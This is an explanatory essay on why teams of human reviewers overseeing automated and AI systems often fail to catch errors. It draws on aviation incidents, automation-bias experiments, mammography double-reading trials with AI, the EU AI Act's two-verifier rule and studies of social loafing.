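# Groupthink and shared expectations when teams oversee AI together

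## Why several people watch one automated system, and how they fail

When a machine's mistake could kill people or do other serious damage, the organisation that runs it usually has more than one person watch it. Two pilots share one set of flight computers. An air-defence crew monitors a system that sorts aircraft into friendly and hostile. A firm that uses an AI model to screen documents may have a second reviewer check what the first one passed. In each case, the hope is that one person will catch what another misses. Psychologists, accident investigators and armed forces have tested for decades whether this works, mostly with cockpit and combat crews, and it often doesn't. They study how people respond to automated recommendations, meaning any classification, warning or advice that a machine gives to people who make or confirm a decision, such as a collision warning or an AI model's classification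 of a scan as showing no tumour.

Airlines have more detailed written procedures than most industries for sharing the job of watching an automated system. In *AC 120-71B* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration advises them to have one pilot flying and the other monitoring at all times. The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path even while the autopilot steers, and hands over control before doing anything distracting. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the aircraft's systems, and calls out any deviation. If the monitoring pilot calls "one dot high" (slightly above the correct glide path) on an approach, the flying pilot should answer "correcting" and then correct the path. If two calls in a row get no response, the airline's procedures may call for the monitoring pilot to take control and abandon the landing.

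The pilots also have to watch the computers. An autopilot works in modes, such as holding an altitude or following an approach path, and it can change mode without a command from either pilot. Both pilots are responsible for reading the small display that shows which mode is active. The FAA also wants the monitoring pilot to consider that the displays may be wrong and to keep checking them against other evidence. The monitoring pilot therefore watches for errors by both the flying pilot and the machine, while the flying pilot watches for any wrong setting that the monitoring pilot enters.

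The FAA describes this checking as potentially the last barrier before an accident, and says it lapses easily. People are bad at watching continuously for something that rarely happens. They get bored in quiet periods, rush in busy ones, and often do not notice that their monitoring has slipped. A pilot running through a checklist may see the expected switch position instead of the real one. ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, names Colgan Air 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as accidents that show every kind of monitoring deficiency. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, and nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged until the aircraft flew into the Florida Everglades.

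### The terms

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it.

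Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance is slightly broader than commission error because it includes accepting bad advice when nothing else in view contradicts it. Both terms describe an outcome without identifying its cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user trusted the machine too much, when several mechanisms can produce the same mistake, and more training or a new procedure will not address all of them.

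Other terms describe groups. Irving Janis used "groupthink" for cases where a cohesive group's drive to agree overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. Psychologists still dispute how well the evidence supports his theory. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. An authority gradient is a difference in rank or standing that makes it hard for a junior person to challenge a senior one.

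### One person with an imperfect aid

Any claim about teams needs a baseline of what one person does alone with the same machine. In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates each worked alone on a simplified flight task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever a symbol on a map passed a waypoint, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Over eight runs of just over eight minutes each, 100 events required a button press.

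Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Wrong instructions led to more errors. On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

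The aid still helped overall. Its users responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students who worked without it. They got about eleven more right than the unaided group on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer right on the other twelve. If people had kept responding at the same rates, an aid that failed on more than roughly one event in five would have reduced the total number of correct responses. This count also treats every miss as equal, though some misses matter more than others in a real cockpit.

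The aid announced 94% of events, and its users guessed that it announced about 81%. They still followed its wrong instructions about two times in three, so blind trust is a poor explanation for these errors. Reduced responsibility may be a better one. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and higher for commission errors). However, Skitka asked about this after the session, so some students may have been describing what they had just done. The participants were also students with ten minutes of practice, so the exact rates should not be applied to professionals. The gap between the two groups is a more reliable finding. In Skitka's next experiment, adding a second student at the same screen did not lower either kind of error.

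### Why teams need shared expectations

People in a team act on what they see and on what they expect their colleagues to do. A shared mental model is the common understanding of task, equipment and situation that lets team members anticipate one another. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas explain in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* that fast-moving tasks depend on such a model because a crew under attack, or on a difficult approach, has no time to discuss who will do what. If its members read the same cues in the same way, each can supply what the next person needs without being asked. In one study they review, the more effective military teams tended to offer information before anyone requested it. In another, pairs under heavy workload passed resources correctly without a spoken plan.

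Team members need not have identical knowledge. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter pilot and the officer who runs the radar. The pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but should recognize when the officer cannot get a crucial piece of information from the scope, and should provide it.

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly combat missions on a desktop simulator. Pairs whose members understood the task and the teamwork in similar ways worked together better, and so performed better. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), who pooled studies on the subject, write that research has consistently found such similarity to be a foundation of team success.

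*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) measured separately how much teammates agreed about their work and how accurate their understanding was. The study followed 71 newly formed combat teams of the Singapore Army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, every member rated how closely related each pair of 14 statements about tasks and equipment was, then did the same for 14 statements about working together. Software turned each person's ratings into a network of linked ideas. A team's similarity was the share of links its members had in common, and its accuracy was how closely their networks resembled those of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six tasks in the jungle, including laying an ambush and evacuating casualties.

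Similarity and accuracy both predicted the scores. For the models of tasks and equipment, the correlation with performance was 0.29 for similarity and 0.42 for accuracy. Together they explained 19% of the variation in performance after Lim and Klein controlled for differences between battalions.

They had also expected agreement to help most when the shared picture was accurate, because Mathieu and colleagues had warned that "similarity does not equal quality". They found no such effect, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that agreement helps as much when the picture is wrong. A sample of 71 teams has limited power to detect such an interaction, and similarity and accuracy rose together (a correlation of 0.57), so probably few of the teams agreed firmly on something false. The ratings also captured general knowledge of soldiering, and a crew can agree about procedure while being jointly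 mistaken about a particular aircraft on the screen.

Shared expectations save a crew time by making talk unnecessary, but when those expectations are wrong, talking might have exposed the mistake. A crew member who hears what he or she expected to hear has no reason to ask a question. Colleagues take the silence for agreement, and each becomes surer because the others seem sure. When all of them took their first impression from the same machine, or from the same remark by a superior, their confidence rests on a single source.

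### Following a wrong machine, overriding a right one

A team can accept a machine output that is wrong or override one that is right. In 2003, Patriot missile crews made the first mistake when they fired on friendly aircraft that their system had classified as enemy missiles. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes made the second when they treated an airliner as an attacker, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing. Teaching crews to doubt the machine should make the first mistake rarer but makes the second more likely, and drilling them to obey it has the opposite effect.

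On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew overrode a correct instruction from an automated system. A Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same altitude on a clear night. Both carried TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

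Forty-three seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They had seen the other aircraft on their display and, in the BFU's view, already expected to have to avoid it, so the instruction matched what they had in mind. The airline's chief pilot, acting as instructor, ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. Seven seconds after the controller began speaking, TCAS issued the opposite command. The copilot pointed out that it said "climb". The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The discussion ended when the controller, having had no reply to the first instruction, repeated it.

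The Boeing's pilots had meanwhile received and obeyed a TCAS command to descend. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. In *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, a statement printed with the report's appendices, Switzerland noted that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

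Rank may have played a part. The copilot had no official role on that leg of the flight, and the person who answered was the most senior pilot in the company. But the crew had other reasons to keep descending. The controller's instruction came first, and the aircraft was already descending when TCAS commanded a climb. The airline's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS command. The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules like these, including international ones, among the causes of the accident. Neither of the two pilots at the controls had ever followed a real TCAS command, and the airline had no simulator where they could have practised.

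## How much protection a second reviewer adds

The number of errors that get past two reviewers depends on how often each reviewer misses an error and how often both miss the same one. The overlap is harder to measure, because an error that both miss may never be discovered. Breast cancer screening provides unusually good data on this overlap, because many programmes have two readers examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a cancer that both miss often becomes apparent within a few years.

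### When both miss the same error

Suppose two people check an AI's output, each misses a share q of its errors, and either can stop the output by objecting. A wrong output then gets through only when both miss the error. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing an error makes the other no more or less likely to miss it, the chance that both miss it is q × q. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would then both miss 9% of them.

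Reviewers often miss the same things, however. The correlation between their misses, written ρ (rho), is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both people miss exactly the same errors. To bring it into the calculation, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both people miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, and the covariance of the scores is the joint miss rate minus q². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ. Solving for the joint miss rate gives:

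chance that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.30 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a problem is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, more than twice the 0.09 for independent reviewers. The second reviewer now catches 35% of what the first one missed, compared with 70% if they were independent. For example, ρ = 0.5 if the two people form a single shared judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. They then both miss 30% of problems in the first half and 9% in the second, which averages 19.5%.

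A weaker second reviewer can be the better choice if their misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 30% of errors, a second who independently misses 40% leaves 12% undetected (0.30 × 0.40). A second reviewer who misses the same errors as the first leaves all 30% undetected.

The calculation so far assumes that each person checks as carefully as they would alone. Suppose instead that sharing the task raises each reviewer's miss rate from 0.30 to 0.45. At ρ = 0.5, the pair then misses 0.2025 + 0.5 × 0.2475 = 0.326 of the errors, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. Setting the formula equal to 0.30 gives q² + q = 0.6, so the second reviewer adds no benefit once each person's miss rate q reaches about 0.42, a rise of 12 percentage points. If the reviewers were independent, their individual miss rates could rise to about 0.55 before the pair did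 worse than one person. The 0.45 is only an illustration, but experiments have found that people can check less when others share the job.

Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors with the automated aid as students working alone, and two explanations fit the formula. Both students may have relied on the aid's messages and ignored the gauges, which would put ρ close to 1. Or each may have checked less because the other was there. Hiding the aid's message from one student would reduce the overlap in the first case but would do little in the second.

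### What each decision rule costs

The formula applies under a decision rule in which one objection is enough to stop an output. Under this rule, a second reviewer can also add false alarms, which are objections that stop correct outputs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a share f of correct outputs, the pair wrongly stops 2f minus the share to which both object. That joint share follows the same formula as joint misses, f² + ρf(1 − f).

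"Both must confirm" can describe two opposite rules. If two officers must confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, either can block a wrong match. If both must confirm an objection before it counts, either can let a wrong match stand. The table below therefore names each rule by what it takes to stop the machine's output. In the table, each reviewer misses 30% of errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct outputs.

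| Rule | Missed errors, ρ = 0 | Missed errors, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two can stop it | 9% | 19.5% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Two must agree to stop it | 51% | 40.5% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 25.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Two must reach consensus | 17.4% | 23.7% | 4.6% | 7.3% |

In the majority figures, ρ = 0.5 means that all three people share one judgement in half of the cases. The consensus figures assume that the person who is right prevails in four out of five disagreements.

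As the two reviewers' judgements become more correlated, the results of every decision rule move closer to those of a single reviewer. Letting either reviewer stop an output cuts missed errors by 21 percentage points when the reviewers are independent. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both this reduction and the number of added false alarms are half as large. Requiring both reviewers to object protects correct outputs well but misses more errors than one reviewer would. An organisation might still choose this rule if it is worried about people overriding the AI when it is right.

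When two reviewers must reach a consensus, the benefit depends entirely on how well their discussion resolves disagreements, because if they agree from the start there is nothing to settle. If a coin toss decided the disagreements, the pair would miss 30% of errors and raise false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, the same rates as one reviewer. If the reviewer who objects always gives way, the result is the same as requiring both reviewers to object.

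The choice of rule also depends on how rare errors are. If two reviewers with ρ = 0.5 check 10,000 machine outputs, of which 50 are wrong, an either-can-stop rule catches about five more errors than a single reviewer would, but wrongly stops about 450 more correct outputs. In cancer screening, each of those 450 would be a healthy woman called back for tests. This is why many screening programmes send disagreements to a third reader or a panel instead of acting on a single reader's suspicion.

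### Majorities and the Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for majorities is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose the members vote independently and each has the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority in any odd-sized group of three or more is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single member, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

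If each voter is right 70% of the time and judges independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. The gain is smaller when judgements are not independent. If all the voters share one judgement in half of the cases, a majority of eleven is right 81% of the time, and no group can exceed 85%, whatever its size. Condorcet's result therefore supports adding reviewers only if the new ones bring separate judgements.

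The other condition, that p is above one half, can fail when a machine misleads people. Skitka's students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, so they were right only about a third of the time on those events. If each student had been equally likely to err, a majority vote of three would have followed 72% of the wrong instructions, even with independent votes. If any one of the three could have stopped the action, only 28% would have gone through. Averaged over all events, the same students were right almost nine times in ten, which would have made a majority vote look safe.

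### Why reviewers' errors coincide

Reviewers miss the same errors when their oversights have a common cause. Stale data on a shared display will mislead both people who read it, however carefully each looks. Two people who learned from the same examples are likely to overlook the same unusual case. The similar understanding that helped Lim and Klein's combat teams is a drawback here, because a checker who understands the task exactly as a colleague does will tend to have the same gaps.

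An AI's output can also push reviewers toward the same judgment if they all see it before forming a view. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support*, radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they flagged 59% as suspicious. With the AI's scores and markings in view, they flagged 46%, closer to the 36% the AI flagged by itself. They found fewer of the cancers (78%, down from 84%) but wrongly flagged far fewer of the healthy women (15%, down from 33%).

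Many hospitals would accept that exchange, but two radiologists who both move towards the same AI probably also move towards each other, which makes both more likely to miss a cancer that the AI scored low. The study compared flagging rates and did not measure how much the readers' misses overlapped. A department could limit the risk by having at least one reader record a verdict before seeing the AI's output. Using a second AI model as the checker would not guarantee independence, since different models can make the same errors.

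A colleague's verdict can influence a reviewer in the same way as the AI's. Teams usually guard against this with a blind review, in which the second reviewer does not see the first reviewer's decision.

### Blinded and non-blinded double reading

A screening programme in the south of the Netherlands tested this precaution on 87,487 mammograms between July 2009 and July 2011. Two radiologists read each one, and in alternate months the programme hid the first reader's opinion from the second. If the two disagreed, the programme always referred the woman to hospital. The researchers then followed the women for two years to find interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds.

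The programme found 83% of the cancers with blinded reading and 76% with non-blinded reading. One suspicious reader was enough for a referral, so both readers missed roughly 17% of the cancers with blinded reading and 24% with non-blinded reading. If each reader alone missed 30%, as in the example above, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.4 for blinded reading and 0.7 for non-blinded reading. The 30% is an assumption, so these values show only how much the overlap would have to change to explain the result.

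Per 1,000 women, blinding would lead to 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but also 4.4 more recalls. The difference in cancers found at screening (7.4 against 6.5 per 1,000) could be due to chance, but the difference in the share of all cancers found was statistically significant. The researchers recommended blinding. The region adopted it in 2015, according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management of axillary lymph node metastases*.

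*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found a different pattern in the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision because the software showed the word "Entered" in its place. When the readers disagreed, a third reader or a group arbitrated.

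Seeing the first reader's decision to recall made the second reader more likely to agree with it. For women attending their first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader's verdict was "normal", the second reader recalled 2.3% of the women whether or not the verdict was visible.

Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second was associated with slightly fewer recalls in England (3.96% of women against 4.16%) but led to more in the Netherlands. The decision rules explain part of this difference. In England, a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall usually prevents arbitration, and the woman goes for tests that a panel might have judged unnecessary. Blinding exposes the disagreement, so the panel can dismiss the case. The Dutch programme had no arbitration, so a woman recalled by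 the first reader would have gone to hospital even if the second reader had disagreed.

But the decision rules do not explain everything. If the two Dutch groups were otherwise alike, blinding can only have increased referrals by leading second readers to raise more suspicions of their own about women the first reader had passed. That implies that second readers who could see a "normal" sometimes deferred to it, which Cooper and colleagues did not find. One possible reason for the difference is that readers are more tempted to defer when nobody else will look at the case. A Dutch second reader who disagreed sent the woman to hospital on that judgement alone, while an English one only sent the case to colleagues.

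The English comparison is also the weaker of the two, because the centres chose whether to blind. First readers, who never saw another reader's verdict, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), so the centres must have differed in other ways. Those differences are less likely to explain the whole effect, because blinding was also associated with fewer recalls at six centres that used both methods, covering 179,573 women. The rate of cancers found was about the same with and without blinding. Blinding seems to make the second opinion more independent in both countries, but whether it leads to more cancers found or fewer needless tests depends on how disagreements are handled.

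### When a panel knows that only the AI objected

A panel that settles disagreements can reintroduce the influence that blinding removed. In an Irish programme, radiologists met every two weeks to discuss mammograms on which two human readers had disagreed. Health Imaging reports that they discussed more than 2,500 women, decided that 60% needed no further assessment, and later learned of eight interval cancers over the five years of the study. The panels therefore rejected most false alarms, and only about one in 190 of the women they dismissed had an interval cancer.

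*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial in which two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Neither radiologist could see the other's verdict or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. These two could see all the earlier verdicts, including the AI's score and the area it had marked.

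Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found.

| Readers whose flags count | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

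The AI alone led to slightly fewer cancers being found than the two radiologists did, but the AI paired with one radiologist led to more. Dembrower and colleagues infer that the AI and the radiologists respond to somewhat different features of the image. Such differences keep the correlation between reviewers low, which makes a second reviewer worth having. The pair also raised 21% more flags than two radiologists, but the panel rejected enough of them that recalls were 4% lower.

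The table cannot give a value for ρ because only women with a flag had further tests, so any cancer that all three readers missed is missing from the trial's data. Estimating the true joint miss rate requires counting the cancers that appear later. Lunit also reimbursed the hospital for its costs, although the funders had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

A 2025 follow-up analysis looked at how the panel treated flags from different readers. The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

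| Who flagged the mammogram | Share the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women three times as often after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI alone, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancers being found per 1,000 flags. When two radiologists agreed, the panel recalled more than half of the women, but only one in forty of those recalled had cancer. When one radiologist and the AI agreed, one in four of the women recalled had cancer. Two people with similar training can raise the same false alarm, so their agreement adds less evidence than it appears to.

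Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panel members were inclined to dismiss flags from the AI alone because they knew that two colleagues had looked at the images and found nothing. If so, when a panel overrides a correct AI, it does so partly because the AI is outnumbered. A general distrust of the software would produce the same pattern. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because a lone AI flag always had two radiologists against it, while a lone radiologist's flag had one radiologist and the AI against it.

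The high cancer rate among women recalled after an AI flag doesn't prove that the panel dismissed too many flags, because a panel that recalled only the women with the most alarming flags would get a high rate even if all its dismissals were right. The count per 1,000 flags is better evidence, because the AI's flags led to more cancers being found even though the panel followed up far fewer of them. Counting the cancers that later appeared among the women the panel sent home would settle the matter, and AuntMinnie reports that the investigators planned to do this once enough time had passed. A hospital could test the head-counting explanation more directly by showing some panels the marked area without telling them who marked it.

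A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, has already counted interval cancers, though for a different arrangement. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard double reading or screening in which AI sorted the mammograms for the radiologists (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), which met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no worse. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups (The ASCO Post). Since the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work, a low miss rate does not seem to require two people to read every image. MASAI did not test whether its readers would have done better without seeing the AI's output first.

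### Two verifiers under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act makes a second reviewer compulsory for one kind of AI, remote biometric identification. The Future of Privacy Forum, following the Act's definition, describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a camera system might search a crowd for faces on a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match, or base a decision on it, unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

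The rule has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but the exception applies only if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the protection could be missing where a mistake does the most harm. Without such a law, a police force is still bound by the two-person rule.

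Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new date for this category of system at 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards arrived late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the date and notes that only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by then.

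Systems in use before December 2027 fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Some public bodies could therefore keep acting on matches without a second verifier for more than three years from now, unless other laws forbid it.

In the terms used above, Article 14(5) is an either-can-stop rule, because a false match leads to action only if both verifiers accept it. If each verifier accepts 30% of false matches, the pair accepts 9% when they judge independently and 19.5% at ρ = 0.5. Much of the protection therefore depends on what "separately" means, which the article does not define. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the two verifiers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system, according to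 the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

On a loose reading, the rule would be met if an operator accepted a match and a colleague then clicked "confirm". The mammography results suggest that this would add much less protection than two independent checks. English second readers were more likely to agree with a recall when they could see it, and "this is the person" is a positive verdict of the same kind. For the rule to work, each verifier should record a decision before learning the other's, and should compare the original images without seeing the system's confidence score. The operator has usually seen that score already, which is a reason for at least one verifier to be someone else. It would also help to show the verifiers several similar faces without marking the system's pick, so that they have to find the match themselves.

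The Act does not explicitly require any of these steps. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the neighbouring provisions, and these could define "separately".

Even two fully independent verifiers protect only against false matches. They will also block some correct matches (between 14.5% and 19%, if each verifier wrongly rejects one in ten). And they see only the matches the system proposes, so they can't catch its failure to recognise someone on the watch list.

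## Why people check less when others share the task

The figures for two verifiers under Article 14(5) are based on the assumption that each checks as carefully as they would alone, but in experiments, people checking in pairs often check less carefully. A person who knows a colleague is checking the same thing may look less often or less closely, and this sometimes cancels most of what the colleague adds.

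### Diffusion, loafing and reliance on the machine

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an emergency. Students talked over an intercom with recorded voices they believed were other people, one of whom seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they believed that one other person was listening, and to 31% with four others. If five real listeners had each acted with a probability of 31%, independently of one another, at least one would have gone for help 84% of the time, about as often as a student who believed they were the only listener.

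Later work qualified this. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled the bystander experiments and found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of street conflicts in three countries and found that somebody intervened in about nine out of ten. But a machine's error is usually harder to notice than a street fight, so the footage gives little reason to expect that someone on a review team will step in.

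Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. It differs from diffusion, which concerns whether people feel obliged to act at all. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. Skitka cites an experiment that found the same effect in mental work. People in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

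The two problems call for different remedies. If a reviewer doesn't read an AI's output because they expect a colleague to, naming one responsible person may help. If the reviewer accepts the job but skims, measuring each person's work may help more. Neither remedy necessarily stops people from handing responsibility to the machine, which can happen even without colleagues, since the students who told Skitka that the aid let them off-load responsibility were working alone.

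Formally, a decision procedure admits diffusion if it can leave two parties responsible for the same outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates this with two factories on a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute, so either could have saved them, and both are responsible. The either-can-stop rule has the same structure. In theory it catches the most errors, but it also lets each reviewer say the other was responsible.

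### Skitka's two-person crews

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. All of them used the flight simulation from her first experiment, but for four runs instead of eight. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. In each pair, the student acting as pilot kept the marker on its target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

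She also varied the training. One group of crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to check them. A third group heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, learned how omission and commission errors arise, and had to verify every instruction. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction.

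On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either number. Only the training about the errors themselves helped. Crews that received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training and 3.31 among crews who had simply been told to verify. No form of training reduced the number of missed events. One possible reason is that a trained person can remember to check a wrong instruction when they see it on the screen, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event.

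Two independent checkers should have done much better. A person who misses 1.85 out of six events misses 31% of them. If two such people's misses were independent, they would both miss 9.5% of the events, or about 0.57. By the same reasoning, they would both follow about 1.8 of the wrong instructions instead of 3.25. Both estimates use the average for all crews because Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and solo students.

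The second student may still have helped. Given how widely the scores varied, a comparison of 48 crews with 48 had better than a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a fall from 1.85 to 0.57, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a fall half that size. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the full benefit of independence but weak evidence against a modest one. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, and when they noticed something they had to get the pilot to act on it. Professional crews train for this, unlike students who have just met. NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with pilots, who also made these errors in crews of two. The simulation had no comparable group of solo pilots, so it could not show whether the second pilot had prevented any errors.

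### The Berlin experiments on shared checking

Skitka did not record how often each student looked at the gauges, so we can't tell from her results whether the pairs loafed. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin, built a task that records people's checks. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), they had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals using mental arithmetic, worked valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To verify a diagnosis fully, they had to click open two raw readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen.

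Some participants did all of this alone. Others met a partner who would supervise the same chambers from behind a partition. They learned that the experimenters would evaluate only the pair's joint performance on that task. Partners could not talk or see each other's checks.

Participants working alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses on average. Those with a partner checked 84.56, a quarter fewer. Pairs covered 125.00 diagnoses, counting any that either partner had checked, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as often as the solo participants, independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore reduced the expected gain from a second person by about half. The other half may be a real benefit that an experiment with 36 people was too small to confirm.

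Solo participants checked slightly more as the 48 minutes went on, and those with a partner checked slightly less, so most of the pairs' lead came early. The experiment does not show whether this decline would continue over a control-room shift, which lasts far longer. Participants with a partner reported being no less motivated than the others, so a supervisor would probably not have discovered the problem by asking them. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured missed checks but could not measure missed errors.

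Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan. If loafing lowers individual reliability by about 15% with each person added, crews of two or three still outperform one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

A follow-up by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures for participants to find and tested a remedy. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. People who shared the task but expected individual feedback checked about as much as solo participants, and their pairs did better than one person. Since the feedback was due only after the session, expecting it was enough to keep them checking. An earlier paper by Conte and Jacobs, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), is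 compatible with this. It found that sharing an error-checking task could either strengthen or obscure accountability, and that people who were accountable worked more accurately and for longer.

### Checking one after the other

Reviewers of AI output often work in sequence, as the two readers of a mammogram do. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022 with another chemical-plant task, and Cymek (2024) summarises the experiments in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. When the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, neither loafed. When second checkers could see the verdicts of a highly reliable colleague, they checked much less and found fewer defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. The first checkers, who knew that a colleague would see their work, did not loaf.

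Pairs still found more defects than solo checkers in both versions. A second reviewer who slacks off can therefore be worth having, though less so than planners assumed.

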